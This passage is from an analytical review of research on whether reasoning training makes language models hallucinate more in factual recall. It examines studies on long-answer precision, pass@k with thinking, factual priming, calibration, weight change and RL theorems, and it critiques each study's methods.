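QwQ-32B made about 28 more claims per answer than Qwen2.5-32B, but only about 5 of them were supported. Longer answers could explain all of QwQ-32B's loss of precision if about a fifth of the additional claims were correct. GPT-4o's additional material was far more accurate. If its number of claims grew in proportion to its word count, the extra 400 words in its longest biographies were about 90% accurate. But GPT-4o may have had more unused facts to draw on, and the two studies scored answers differently.

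Length explains at most about 4 points of R1's 10-point drop in precision. R1 made only about 4 more claims than V3, and if it had matched V3's supported claims and added 4 unsupported ones, precision would have fallen by about 4 points. R1 must also have made fewer supported claims than V3, with unsupported ones in their place.

### Finding one fact or choosing dozens

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) argues that thinking helps mainly by letting a model recall facts that it has stored but can't produce directly. A short question specifies which fact to look for, so when R1 has to name a singer's birthplace, it can use its whole chain of thought to recall that one fact. If asked for the singer's biography, R1 has to choose what to include, and it would have to search its memory separately for dozens of facts. It could still recall individual facts better than V3 when asked for them. This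 explanation fits both results, but the Meta study didn't test it.

Guessing also affects the two measures differently. A wrong guess on SimpleQA doesn't lower accuracy if the model would otherwise have declined to answer, while each wrong claim in a long answer lowers precision. A model that is more willing to guess could therefore score higher on SimpleQA but have lower precision in long answers. But R1 also gave fewer supported facts than V3, which more guessing alone should not cause.

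To find out whether R1's errors in a biography come from poor recall or from a poor choice of claims, researchers could ask R1 and V3 to write one and then ask a separate short question about each fact in it.

### Preference training and style

R1's final RL stage included rewards from models of human preference. If these models give higher scores to full, confident answers without checking their facts, training could make R1's answers more appealing and less precise. GPT-4o's preference for R1's answers is consistent with this explanation.

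In the Meta team's reward experiments on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, precision was lower in the versions that also rewarded answers a language model preferred. This is some controlled evidence that a preference reward can lower precision, but it doesn't establish that one did so in R1. DeepSeek-AI could test this by running its checkpoint from just before the final RL stage on the same benchmarks.

The team suggests that RL for reasoning models concentrates on mathematics and code and neglects factuality, but it didn't test this hypothesis on R1 or QwQ-32B.

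Differences in how specific the answers are could have a similar effect. "The hospital has a busy emergency department" is easier to get right than the number of patients it treats each year. When asked about Bellevue Hospital in New York, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct named the wrong founder and invented a number of annual emergency visits. After training with the factual reward, it left out both. If R1 gives more exact dates and figures than V3, its precision could be lower than V3's even if it has just as much factual knowledge. The Meta team did not compare how specific the two models' answers were.

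### Do errors in the reasoning reach the answer?

Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Only Say What You Know* that reasoning models carry unreliable steps from their chain of thought into the answer. They used VeriScore to mark each step as reliable or unreliable, then had GPT-5 remove or soften the parts of the answer that relied on unreliable steps. In a sample of 1,000 answers, the average VeriScore result rose from 67.8% to 79.8%.

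They then trained models to mark their own steps and write the answer mainly from the reliable ones. On five of the benchmarks the Meta team used, the average F-score rose from 65.6 to 69.1 for Qwen3-8B and from 67.5 to 73.1 for Qwen3-14B. Training Qwen3-8B to abstain reduced its score to 30.2. Declining to answer a whole question also discards the supported facts the answer would have contained.

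These results suggest that the reasoning contains useful signs of which claims to leave out. Like Li and Ng's hand check of R1's errors, they don't show that reasoning caused the false claims. Zhao, Liu and colleagues found that an early error had little effect on the rest of an answer. When they put a false statement into the first sentence of GPT-4o's biographies, the precision of the later sentences was 91.2%, compared with 90.8% when they left the first sentence unchanged. A false step in a long chain of thought might have more influence, but they didn't test that.

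### Is there a second comparison?

No other study appears to have compared R1 with V3, or QwQ-32B with Qwen2.5-32B, on the precision of long answers from memory. Luo and colleagues say that reasoning models often hallucinate more than non-reasoning ones, but they cite the Meta study for this and report no comparison of their own.

*LongWeave* (2025), a benchmark for long-form writing, instead ranks DeepSeek R1 above V3, with overall scores of 54.6 and 46.6. This doesn't contradict the Meta result, because the LongWeave score isn't the share of claims that are true.

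*LongWeave* also found that small reasoning models often failed to finish their reasoning and repeated large parts of the input until they ran out of space. Future tests of the distilled models on long answers would need to count unfinished responses separately, because a response that breaks off early can have few supported claims even if none of its claims are false.

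## Why can reasoning help recall in one model and harm it in another?

Reasoning before answering can help a model recall a fact it has stored but wouldn't otherwise produce. But it may also state false facts as it reasons, and answers that follow false facts are wrong more often. Two studies from 2026 provide good evidence that reasoning can help recall. The evidence that false facts cause wrong answers is weaker, and no experiment has established why MiMo-7B-RL-Zero and DeepMath-Zero lost so much accuracy on TriviaQA. Researchers have proposed repetitive reasoning, poor calibration, forgetting and the RL reward as causes of such losses, but each explanation fits only some of the models.

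### Finding an answer in 100 attempts

*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) compares Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B with thinking switched on and off. Each model has the same weights in both modes, so any difference must come from how well it uses its stored facts. The paper tests them on 1,000 questions from a corrected version of SimpleQA and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, which asks for facts such as a book's author or a musician's record label.

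For each question, the team sampled 100 answers in each mode and calculated pass@*k*, the measure that Zhang and colleagues used with *k* = 16. If *c* of the 100 answers are correct, the chance that at least one of *k* answers is correct is:

pass@*k* = 1 − C(100 − *c*, *k*) / C(100, *k*)

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. If 2 of 100 answers are correct, pass@1 is 2%, pass@10 is 19% and pass@50 is 75%. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@*k* at high *k* shows whether the model can produce the answer at all.

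Thinking raised pass@*k* for all three models on both tests, often by more at high *k*. About 90% of the SimpleQA questions ask for a single fact, so most of the gain can't have come from breaking a complex question into steps. Complex questions didn't clearly benefit more, but there were too few of them for a precise comparison.

The largest gain was for Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA, where some pass@*k* values nearly doubled. But this was also the least controlled comparison, because it used the developer's recommended sampling settings, which differ depending on whether thinking is on. The model chose each token from the most likely ones that together had 95% of the probability with thinking on, and 80% with thinking off.

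The lower cutoff can remove a correct answer. Suppose a model gives a wrong name a probability of 85%, the right name 12% and other names 3%. With the 80% cutoff, it can only give the wrong name. With the 95% cutoff, it gives the right name about one time in eight, so it would almost certainly do so at least once in 100 attempts. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the same settings in both modes and still improved, so different cutoffs can't explain the whole effect.

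Gekhman and colleagues also found that reasoning gave less capable models a larger relative benefit. However, their summary measure puts about three quarters of its weight on values of *k* above 50, and Qwen3-32B was the weakest of only three models. The finding is therefore weak evidence of how accurate a small reasoning model is when a user asks it a question once.

### Extra computation and related facts

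The team tested two explanations for the gain, using only Gemini 2.5 Flash. The first is that reasoning acts as a computational buffer. A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so extra tokens before the answer add computation, regardless of their meaning.

To test this, the team replaced the model's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. The table gives the share of single answers that were correct.

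| Test | Thinking off | Repeated filler | Own reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 20.6% | 26.2% | 27.9% |
| EntityQuestions | 45.7% | 55.4% | 56.9% |

The last column covers slightly fewer questions (975 and 961), so the comparison is approximate. Still, meaningless filler appears to have produced most of the gain in single-answer accuracy. The team's conclusion that related facts account for most of the benefit seems to apply mainly at higher values of *k*, where the model's own reasoning outperformed the filler by a wider margin.

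A model might also do better in thinking mode just because its training favoured that mode. To check this, the team ran the model in thinking mode with "Let me think." written only once. Repeating the phrase worked better, so the additional tokens helped. On SimpleQA, the benefit increased up to about 2,048 tokens and then declined.

When asked what year the National Inventors Hall of Fame inducted Mary Engle Pennington, the model answered 2019 with thinking off. With its own reasoning, which contained a plan to search but no useful facts, it gave the correct year, 2018. It also answered 2018 after the long filler, but not after the short one.

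The second explanation is factual priming, in which recalling related facts makes the answer easier to recall. The team extracted the facts from each chain of thought and removed any that repeated the question or directly gave the answer. They then gave the remaining list to the model with thinking off, or inserted it in place of the model's reasoning with thinking on. Both versions did considerably better than filler of similar length. On EntityQuestions, the list with thinking on did as well as the full reasoning.

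For example, with thinking off, the model named the wrong person as the tenth king of Nepal. When thinking was on, its reasoning listed the kings in order. The team then supplied that list without the statement identifying the tenth king, and the model answered correctly even with thinking off.

Some lists still mentioned the correct answer in another context, which could have made it easier to guess. A stricter version that removed every fact containing the answer helped less but still did considerably better than filler, so priming doesn't depend entirely on the answer appearing in the list.

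### When the related facts are false

Related facts help only if the model recalls them correctly. Gekhman and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash use web search to check each fact extracted from a chain of thought. They called the chain "clean" if all its facts were correct, and "hallucinated" if at least one was false.

| Test | Correct answers after clean reasoning | Correct answers after hallucinated reasoning |
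|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 41.4% | 26.4% |
| EntityQuestions | 71.1% | 32.2% |

Harder questions probably lead to more false facts and more wrong answers, which could produce these gaps even if the false facts did no harm. The team therefore compared clean and hallucinated reasoning on the same question, using questions with at least ten examples of each. They plotted accuracy with hallucinated reasoning against accuracy with clean reasoning and fitted a line. The slope was 0.84 for SimpleQA and 0.86 for EntityQuestions, and the team took a slope below 1 as evidence that hallucinated reasoning harms accuracy.

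However, an ordinary fitted line can have a slope below 1 even when there is no effect. Each question's clean accuracy, plotted on the horizontal axis, is estimated from a limited number of answers, and random errors in these estimates flatten the line. If true accuracies were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, with ten clean answers per question, the slope would be about 0.83 with no effect. More clean answers per question would bring it closer to 1. The average difference in accuracy between the two groups of answers would be better evidence than the slope.

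The fact checks add further uncertainty. The checker had instructions to mark a fact as incorrect if it found no evidence, so some obscure but true facts may have counted as false. The team checked ten facts marked correct and ten marked incorrect by hand, and agreed with every label. With only ten facts in each group, that result is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 26% in either group.

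False facts in a model's reasoning could plausibly lead to false answers, and the pattern fits the confirmation bias that Zhao and colleagues suspected in gpt-oss-20b. But the false facts and the false answers could also have the same cause. If a model confuses two singers with the same surname, it may state the wrong birthplace in its reasoning and name the wrong album in its answer, without one error causing the other. Inserting false facts into otherwise accurate reasoning would test whether they cause wrong answers.

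The team also calculated that if Gemini 2.5 Flash used only reasoning with correct facts, its accuracy would rise from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. These gains are modest, and achieving them would require a way to check the facts.

### Stored facts and missing facts

Thinking can recover a fact only if the model has stored it or can infer it from something else. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, a Google team tried to separate facts that a model never stored from facts that it stored but can't recall. They wrote ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and tested 13 models, using these definitions:

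- **Stored:** the model receives a Wikipedia passage that stops just before the fact. With thinking off, it either completes the sentence correctly or answers a direct question about the fact, in more than half of its gradable attempts.
- **Known:** the model answers four questions without the passage, each correctly in more than half of its gradable attempts. Two ask about the fact in its original direction and two reverse it. For example, one could ask where Oasis played its first gig and another which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

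GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third with thinking off, and 11–12% with thinking on. In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that were stored but not directly known, and at most 20% of those that were not stored.

Thinking helped most with rare facts. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall of stored facts by 20.1 points for Wikipedia's least-read pages and by 11.3 points for its most-read pages. The models also gave more consistently correct answers with thinking on, so the improvement didn't come from trying a wider range of guesses.

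The two definitions exaggerate the gap between storage and recall. A fact counts as stored if the model passes at least one of two tests with the help of a passage of about 100 words. It counts as known only if the model passes all four tests without the passage. A model with an independent 85% chance of passing each test would pass all four only 52% of the time. With a 95% chance, it would pass all four 81% of the time, so a moderate improvement on each question can look like a large recovery of lost facts.

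The only open models tested were Google's Gemma 3 series, prompted to reason step by step. No DeepSeek or Qwen models were included. The smallest Gemma model, with 1 billion parameters, had failed to store 85% of the facts, compared with 23% for the 27-billion-parameter model, so a small model has fewer facts that thinking could recover.

This could explain why, in Yao and colleagues' results, DeepSeek-R1 gained more on SimpleQA than on the easier TriviaQA, while Qwen3-32B gained 4.0 points on TriviaQA but less than one on SimpleQA. R1 is about 20 times as large, so it probably stores many obscure facts that are hard to recall, while Qwen3-32B may never have stored most of them. R1 also had less room to improve on TriviaQA, because its counterpart already scored 76.8%.

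A small model may gain little from thinking because it lacks the facts, but that doesn't explain why reasoning training makes it worse at recall. MiMo-7B-Base could answer many TriviaQA questions that MiMo-7B-RL-Zero could not. Either training damaged the stored facts, or it changed the model's behaviour so that it no longer gave them.

### Repeating an error and changing the answer

Yao and colleagues looked for two behaviours that could produce wrong answers. In "flaw repetition", a model keeps returning to the same faulty idea in different words, sometimes until it runs out of space. In "think-answer mismatch", the final answer differs from the one in the reasoning. For example, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B named Freddie Keppard as the founder of the jazz band Red Hot Peppers in its reasoning, but Fred Hager in its answer.

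The team had Qwen3-32B examine wrong answers from three reasoning models. The table gives the share showing each behaviour.

| Reasoning model | Repetition, SimpleQA | Mismatch, SimpleQA | Repetition, TriviaQA | Mismatch, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-Z1-32B (SFT-then-RL) | 5.6% | 1.0% | 5.8% | 1.0% |
| DeepMath-Zero (RL-only) | 17.8% | 4.6% | 14.7% | 4.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen (distillation-only) | 9.7% | 1.0% | 17.9% | 1.7% |

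The size of the distilled model is unclear, because the text gives 32 billion parameters and the table 7 billion.

Both behaviours were more common in DeepMath-Zero than in GLM-Z1-32B, but most errors had another cause. This was true of at least 77.6% of DeepMath-Zero's wrong answers on SimpleQA and at least 93.4% of GLM-Z1-32B's. These are the shares if no answer showed both behaviours, and any overlap would raise them.

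These behaviours can't explain all of DeepMath-Zero's loss on TriviaQA either. Its accuracy fell by 20.1 points, from 54.5% to 34.4%. The two behaviours affected at most 19.0% of its wrong answers, or about 12.5% of all its responses. Even if all those responses would otherwise have been correct, the behaviours would account for only about 12.5 of the 20.1 points. Their true contribution is probably smaller, because the model would have answered some of those questions wrong anyway.

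The SimpleQA result also weakens the explanation. DeepMath-Zero repeated itself more often in its wrong answers on SimpleQA than in those on TriviaQA, yet its SimpleQA accuracy was slightly higher than its base model's (5.9% compared with 5.3%). Some of the repetition may therefore result from not knowing the answer, since a model with nothing further to recall may keep returning to its first guess.

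Yao and colleagues found neither behaviour in the non-reasoning counterparts they examined, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B. This is partly true by definition, because a model that answers directly has no separate reasoning for its answer to contradict.

### Confidence measured by agreement

Yao and colleagues also suggest that reasoning training can increase hallucination by making a model's confidence less reliable. They asked each model every TriviaQA question ten times and measured its confidence as the share of responses that gave its most common answer. If a model names the same city in eight of ten responses, its confidence is 80%.

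They then calculated the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts the answers into groups by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

ECE = Σ (*n*<sub>b</sub> / *n*) × |accuracy<sub>b</sub> − confidence<sub>b</sub>|

Here *n*<sub>b</sub> is the number of answers in group *b*, and *n* is the total. Suppose a model gives 600 answers with 90% confidence, of which 75% are right, and 400 with 50% confidence, of which 45% are right. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11, compared with 0 for a perfectly calibrated model.

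The table compares these calibration errors with the change in accuracy on the same benchmark.

| Reasoning model | ECE of counterpart | ECE of reasoning model | Change in TriviaQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-Z1-32B | 0.146 | 0.120 | +2.7 points |
| DeepMath-Zero | 0.114 | 0.156 | −20.1 points |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 0.112 | 0.127 | −5.7 points |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.110 | 0.183 | +1.7 points |

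Calibration improved in the SFT-then-RL model and worsened in the other three, as the team's explanation predicts. But it worsened most in Qwen3-14B, which became slightly more accurate on TriviaQA. It worsened less in DeepMath-Zero, even though that model's accuracy fell substantially.

Lower accuracy can also cause a higher calibration error. If a model's answers agree with each other as often as before but are correct less often, the model becomes more overconfident. DeepMath-Zero's poor calibration could therefore be a result of its lost accuracy rather than the cause.

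#### The probe results

The team tested whether the model's internal activations also lacked information about its uncertainty. They trained a probe, a small classifier, to predict from the activations at the end of a question whether the model would answer correctly. They reported the probe's accuracy on a random 20% of TriviaQA questions held out from its training.

Nine of the ten reported probe accuracies are identical, to one decimal place, to the models' own accuracies on TriviaQA:

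| Reasoning model | Probe accuracy, counterpart → reasoning model | TriviaQA accuracy, counterpart → reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-Z1-32B | 68.1% → 70.8% | 68.1% → 70.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 61.1% → 65.1% | 61.1% → 65.1% |
| DeepMath-Zero | 54.5% → 34.4% | 54.5% → 34.4% |
| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 53.9% → 15.5% | 45.4% → 15.5% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 63.2% → 47.2% | 63.2% → 47.2% |

A probe that always predicted "correct" would score about the same as the model's accuracy, but on a random fifth of the questions it would rarely match that accuracy to the decimal in all nine cases. The 15.5% for MiMo-7B-RL-Zero is also implausible for a trained probe, because always predicting "incorrect" would be right about 84.5% of the time. The team may have copied the accuracies into the wrong table. Whatever the reason, these figures aren't separate evidence that the models lost information about their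 own uncertainty.

### Confidence stated in words

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reached a more favourable conclusion about calibration. The researchers asked models to reason through a question, assess their confidence and choose one of ten levels, from "Almost no chance" to "Almost certain". They tested six reasoning models with about 32 billion parameters on six sets of 1,000 questions. The reasoning models were better calibrated than their counterparts on every measure in 33 of the 36 comparisons.

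Two of the sets, TriviaQA and NonambigQA, test recall. NonambigQA is a collection of unambiguous questions from Google searches. The table shows results for four of the reasoning models, with the counterpart's figure first.

| Reasoning model | TriviaQA accuracy | TriviaQA ECE | NonambigQA accuracy | NonambigQA ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 71.8% → 72.7% | 0.129 → 0.042 | 51.7% → 49.1% | 0.297 → 0.195 |
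| OR1-Preview | 71.8% → 73.8% | 0.129 → 0.052 | 51.7% → 47.0% | 0.297 → 0.219 |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 81.4% → 82.4% | 0.084 → 0.029 | 64.0% → 57.0% | 0.246 → 0.209 |
| EXAONE-Deep | 71.5% → 68.7% | 0.130 → 0.104 | 51.1% → 45.2% | 0.302 → 0.288 |

The other two reasoning models were QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B with thinking on. Their results are identical in all 16 places across the two main tables, probably because of a copying error, so the figures for at least one of them must be wrong.

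All four models in the table were better calibrated on NonambigQA but less accurate, so better calibration doesn't guarantee better recall. The accuracy losses are larger than chance would normally produce, except for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's. The results also make the evidence for SFT-then-RL more mixed. GLM-Z1-32B gained a little accuracy over a base model on both tests used by Yao and colleagues, but scored 7.0 points below an instruct model on NonambigQA.

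A low calibration error doesn't guarantee that a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. A model that is right half the time would be perfectly calibrated if it gave every answer 50% confidence. Yoon and colleagues therefore also calculated the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. On TriviaQA, the AUROC rose from 0.675 to 0.777 for GLM-Z1-32B, but only from 0.769 to 0.782 for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B.

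#### Why the calibration results differ

The two studies measure different kinds of confidence. One measures how often a model's responses agree, and the other uses the confidence the model states. If a model gives the same wrong year in all ten responses but states that it is only 60% sure, its confidence is 100% by the first measure and 60% by the second.

The two studies also used different counterparts. Yao and colleagues compared most reasoning models with base models, while Yoon and colleagues compared them with instruct models or, for Qwen3-32B, with its non-thinking mode. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct was very overconfident, choosing a confidence level centred on 85% or 95% for more than 80% of TriviaQA questions. If instruction training causes overconfidence, a reasoning model could be better calibrated than the instruct model but worse than the base model.

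Yoon and colleagues tested more directly whether reasoning made the models' stated confidence better calibrated. They stopped the models at different points in the chain of thought and asked for an answer and a confidence level. Calibration gradually improved along the chain of thought in the reasoning models but not in the instruct models. When asked to identify an ancient Greek politician, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B correctly named Cleisthenes at every point, but its confidence fell when it considered Pericles and rose again when it rejected him.

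Removing alternatives and corrections from the reasoning made calibration worse. Showing instruct models examples of this style of reasoning improved their calibration. Together, these experiments are good evidence that exploring alternatives helps a model judge its answer. However, some reasoning models rarely assessed their confidence without prompting, so the team had to make them do so. Users who don't ask for a confidence level may not see the benefit.

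### Did training erase the facts?

One possible explanation for worse recall is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when further training changes a model's weights. If larger changes erase more facts, the models that changed most should lose the most accuracy. Yao and colleagues tested this simple version of the explanation by measuring the average absolute difference between each reasoning model's weights and those of its base model.

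Models whose weights changed more did not consistently lose more accuracy. In units of 0.01, the average weight change was 0.0040 for DeepMath-Zero, 0.1590 for Qwen3-14B, 0.3374 for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and 1.1529 for GLM-Z1-32B. GLM-Z1-32B's weights changed nearly 300 times as much as DeepMath-Zero's, but it gained accuracy on TriviaQA while DeepMath-Zero lost 20.1 points.

In their discussion, Yao and colleagues conclude that the size of the weight change alone can't explain hallucination, but in the last sentence of their conclusion they suggest that distillation-only and RL-only models may hallucinate because their weights changed less. Taken literally, this can't be right, because a model whose weights didn't change at all would perform exactly like its base model. Small changes might accompany a less complete kind of training, but four models are too few to establish that.

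The average change in weights is also a crude measure of forgetting, because a small change to weights that matter for recall could do more damage than a large change elsewhere. The averages may not be comparable either. For R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the overall figure is higher than the figure for any of the three groups of weights the team listed separately, so it probably isn't a plain average over all the weights.

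The storage test from *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* could distinguish forgetting from a failure to recall. Researchers could give MiMo-7B-Base and MiMo-7B-RL-Zero the same unfinished Wikipedia passages. If both completed the facts equally well but only the base model could answer questions about them, RL would have made stored facts harder to recall. If MiMo-7B-RL-Zero could no longer do either, that would be evidence of forgetting.

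### What the RL theorems explain

Li and Ng offer a mathematical explanation for hallucination after RL. They argue that a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one makes training unstable, keeps the model's output too random and can leave the model stuck on a wrong answer.

#### Unstable updates

RL estimates a gradient, the direction in which to change the weights, from sampled answers. Let *p* be the probability of a correct answer and *G* the size of the gradient it produces. For simplicity, Li and Ng treat *G* as the same for every correct answer. Wrong answers produce no gradient, so a single sample gives:

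mean = *pG*

variance = *pG*² − (*pG*)² = *p*(1 − *p*)*G*²

This variance, *p*(1 − *p*), is largest at *p* = 0.5 and approaches zero as *p* gets smaller, although their theorem states that it is extremely high when *p* is small. The variance relative to the square of the mean, (1 − *p*)/*p*, does grow as *p* gets smaller, and their proof describes the variance as high "relative to its mean".

| Chance of a correct answer, *p* | Variance, *p*(1 − *p*) | Variance relative to the squared mean, (1 − *p*)/*p* |
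|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 9 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 99 |

RL is difficult when correct answers are rare. If each answer has a probability *p* = 0.01 of being correct, a group of 16 has an 85% chance of containing no correct answer, which leaves GRPO with no learning signal from that group. A cold start could help by raising *p* before RL begins. At *p* = 0.3, the relative variance is only 2.3. This fits Yao and colleagues' finding that SFT-then-RL gave better results.

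But noisy updates make learning slower and less reliable without pushing the model toward false statements over true ones, and averaging over more samples reduces the noise. Noise alone therefore doesn't explain why factual recall in particular would suffer.

#### Too much randomness and too little

The second theorem concerns entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads probability across possible answers. Li and Ng argue that a model must keep its entropy above some minimum to find correct answers, and that doing so increases the risk of hallucination. Their argument shows that a model needs some entropy to discover new answers, but not that training maintains it, or that higher entropy on mathematics problems leads to higher entropy on factual questions.

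The third theorem describes the opposite problem, in which a model always gives the same wrong answer. It never receives a reward, so the gradient is zero and the error remains. This is correct and explains why RL may fail to fix an existing error, but it doesn't explain why a model would start to fail on a question it used to answer correctly. Li and Ng call this state a "spurious local optimum", although RL tries to maximise reward and zero is the lowest possible reward.

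All three theorems concern questions that appear in training, so they don't directly predict how RL on mathematics or programming affects a model's answers about history or music.

The theorems also can't explain the results for the distilled models, which had no RL. These models could have learned behaviors R1 acquired during RL, but the theorems don't cover distillation.

### Rewarding false statements behind correct answers

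Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, tested a more specific way that RL could cause factual errors. A reward based only on the final answer also reinforces any false statements in the reasoning, which is the problem Li and Ng designed FSPO to correct. In the paper's illustration, a model correctly names Mount Everest after wrongly stating that it is in Arizona.

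Researchers trained six open models from the Qwen and OLMo families with GRPO on questions from TriviaQA, and separately on questions about a collection of articles and stories called QuALITY. GPT-4.1 mini identified false statements in responses that had earned a reward. It then turned each statement into a multiple-choice question, with the false statement and three other wrong options.

Atmakuru and Goyal measured how often a model chose its own earlier false statement before and after an update that rewarded that statement. The rate rose by an average of 4.83 points, compared with 0.17 points for false statements from questions they kept out of training. The effect appeared in all six models on both sets of questions.

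The models memorised false statements about as strongly when they later corrected them in their reasoning as when they left them uncorrected. A user would see no error in a response with such a correction, because the models had retracted the false statement and the final answer was right.

The effect was also stronger for harder questions, possibly because of how GRPO calculates advantages. A correct response has an advantage of 1.0 when 8 of 16 responses are correct, but 3.9 when it is the only correct one, so training reinforces any false statement in it much more strongly.

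In another test, "None of the above" replaced one of the wrong options and was the right choice. The models chose it 7.23 points less often after RL had rewarded the false statement. This suggests that rewarding errors can make a model less likely to reject a falsehood, although rejecting a multiple-choice option isn't the same as declining to answer an open question.

The experiment follows individual statements through training, so it provides better evidence about cause than a comparison of finished models. A comparison with false statements from unrewarded responses to the same questions would better isolate the effect of the reward. The test also measures whether a model selects a false statement shown to it, not how often it would write that statement unprompted. However, Atmakuru and Goyal found that the false statements became more probable as responses to the original questions,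 which makes an effect on ordinary answers more likely.

The models memorised some false statements but became more accurate overall. Over two passes through the training questions, their average test accuracy rose by 3.22% on TriviaQA and 8.93% on QuALITY.

This process could have affected DeepSeek-R1, whose RL data included some factual questions. It is less likely to explain the large losses on TriviaQA in models trained on mathematics. RL could reinforce a false statement in a mathematics solution in the same way, but such solutions rarely mention the people, places and dates that TriviaQA covers.
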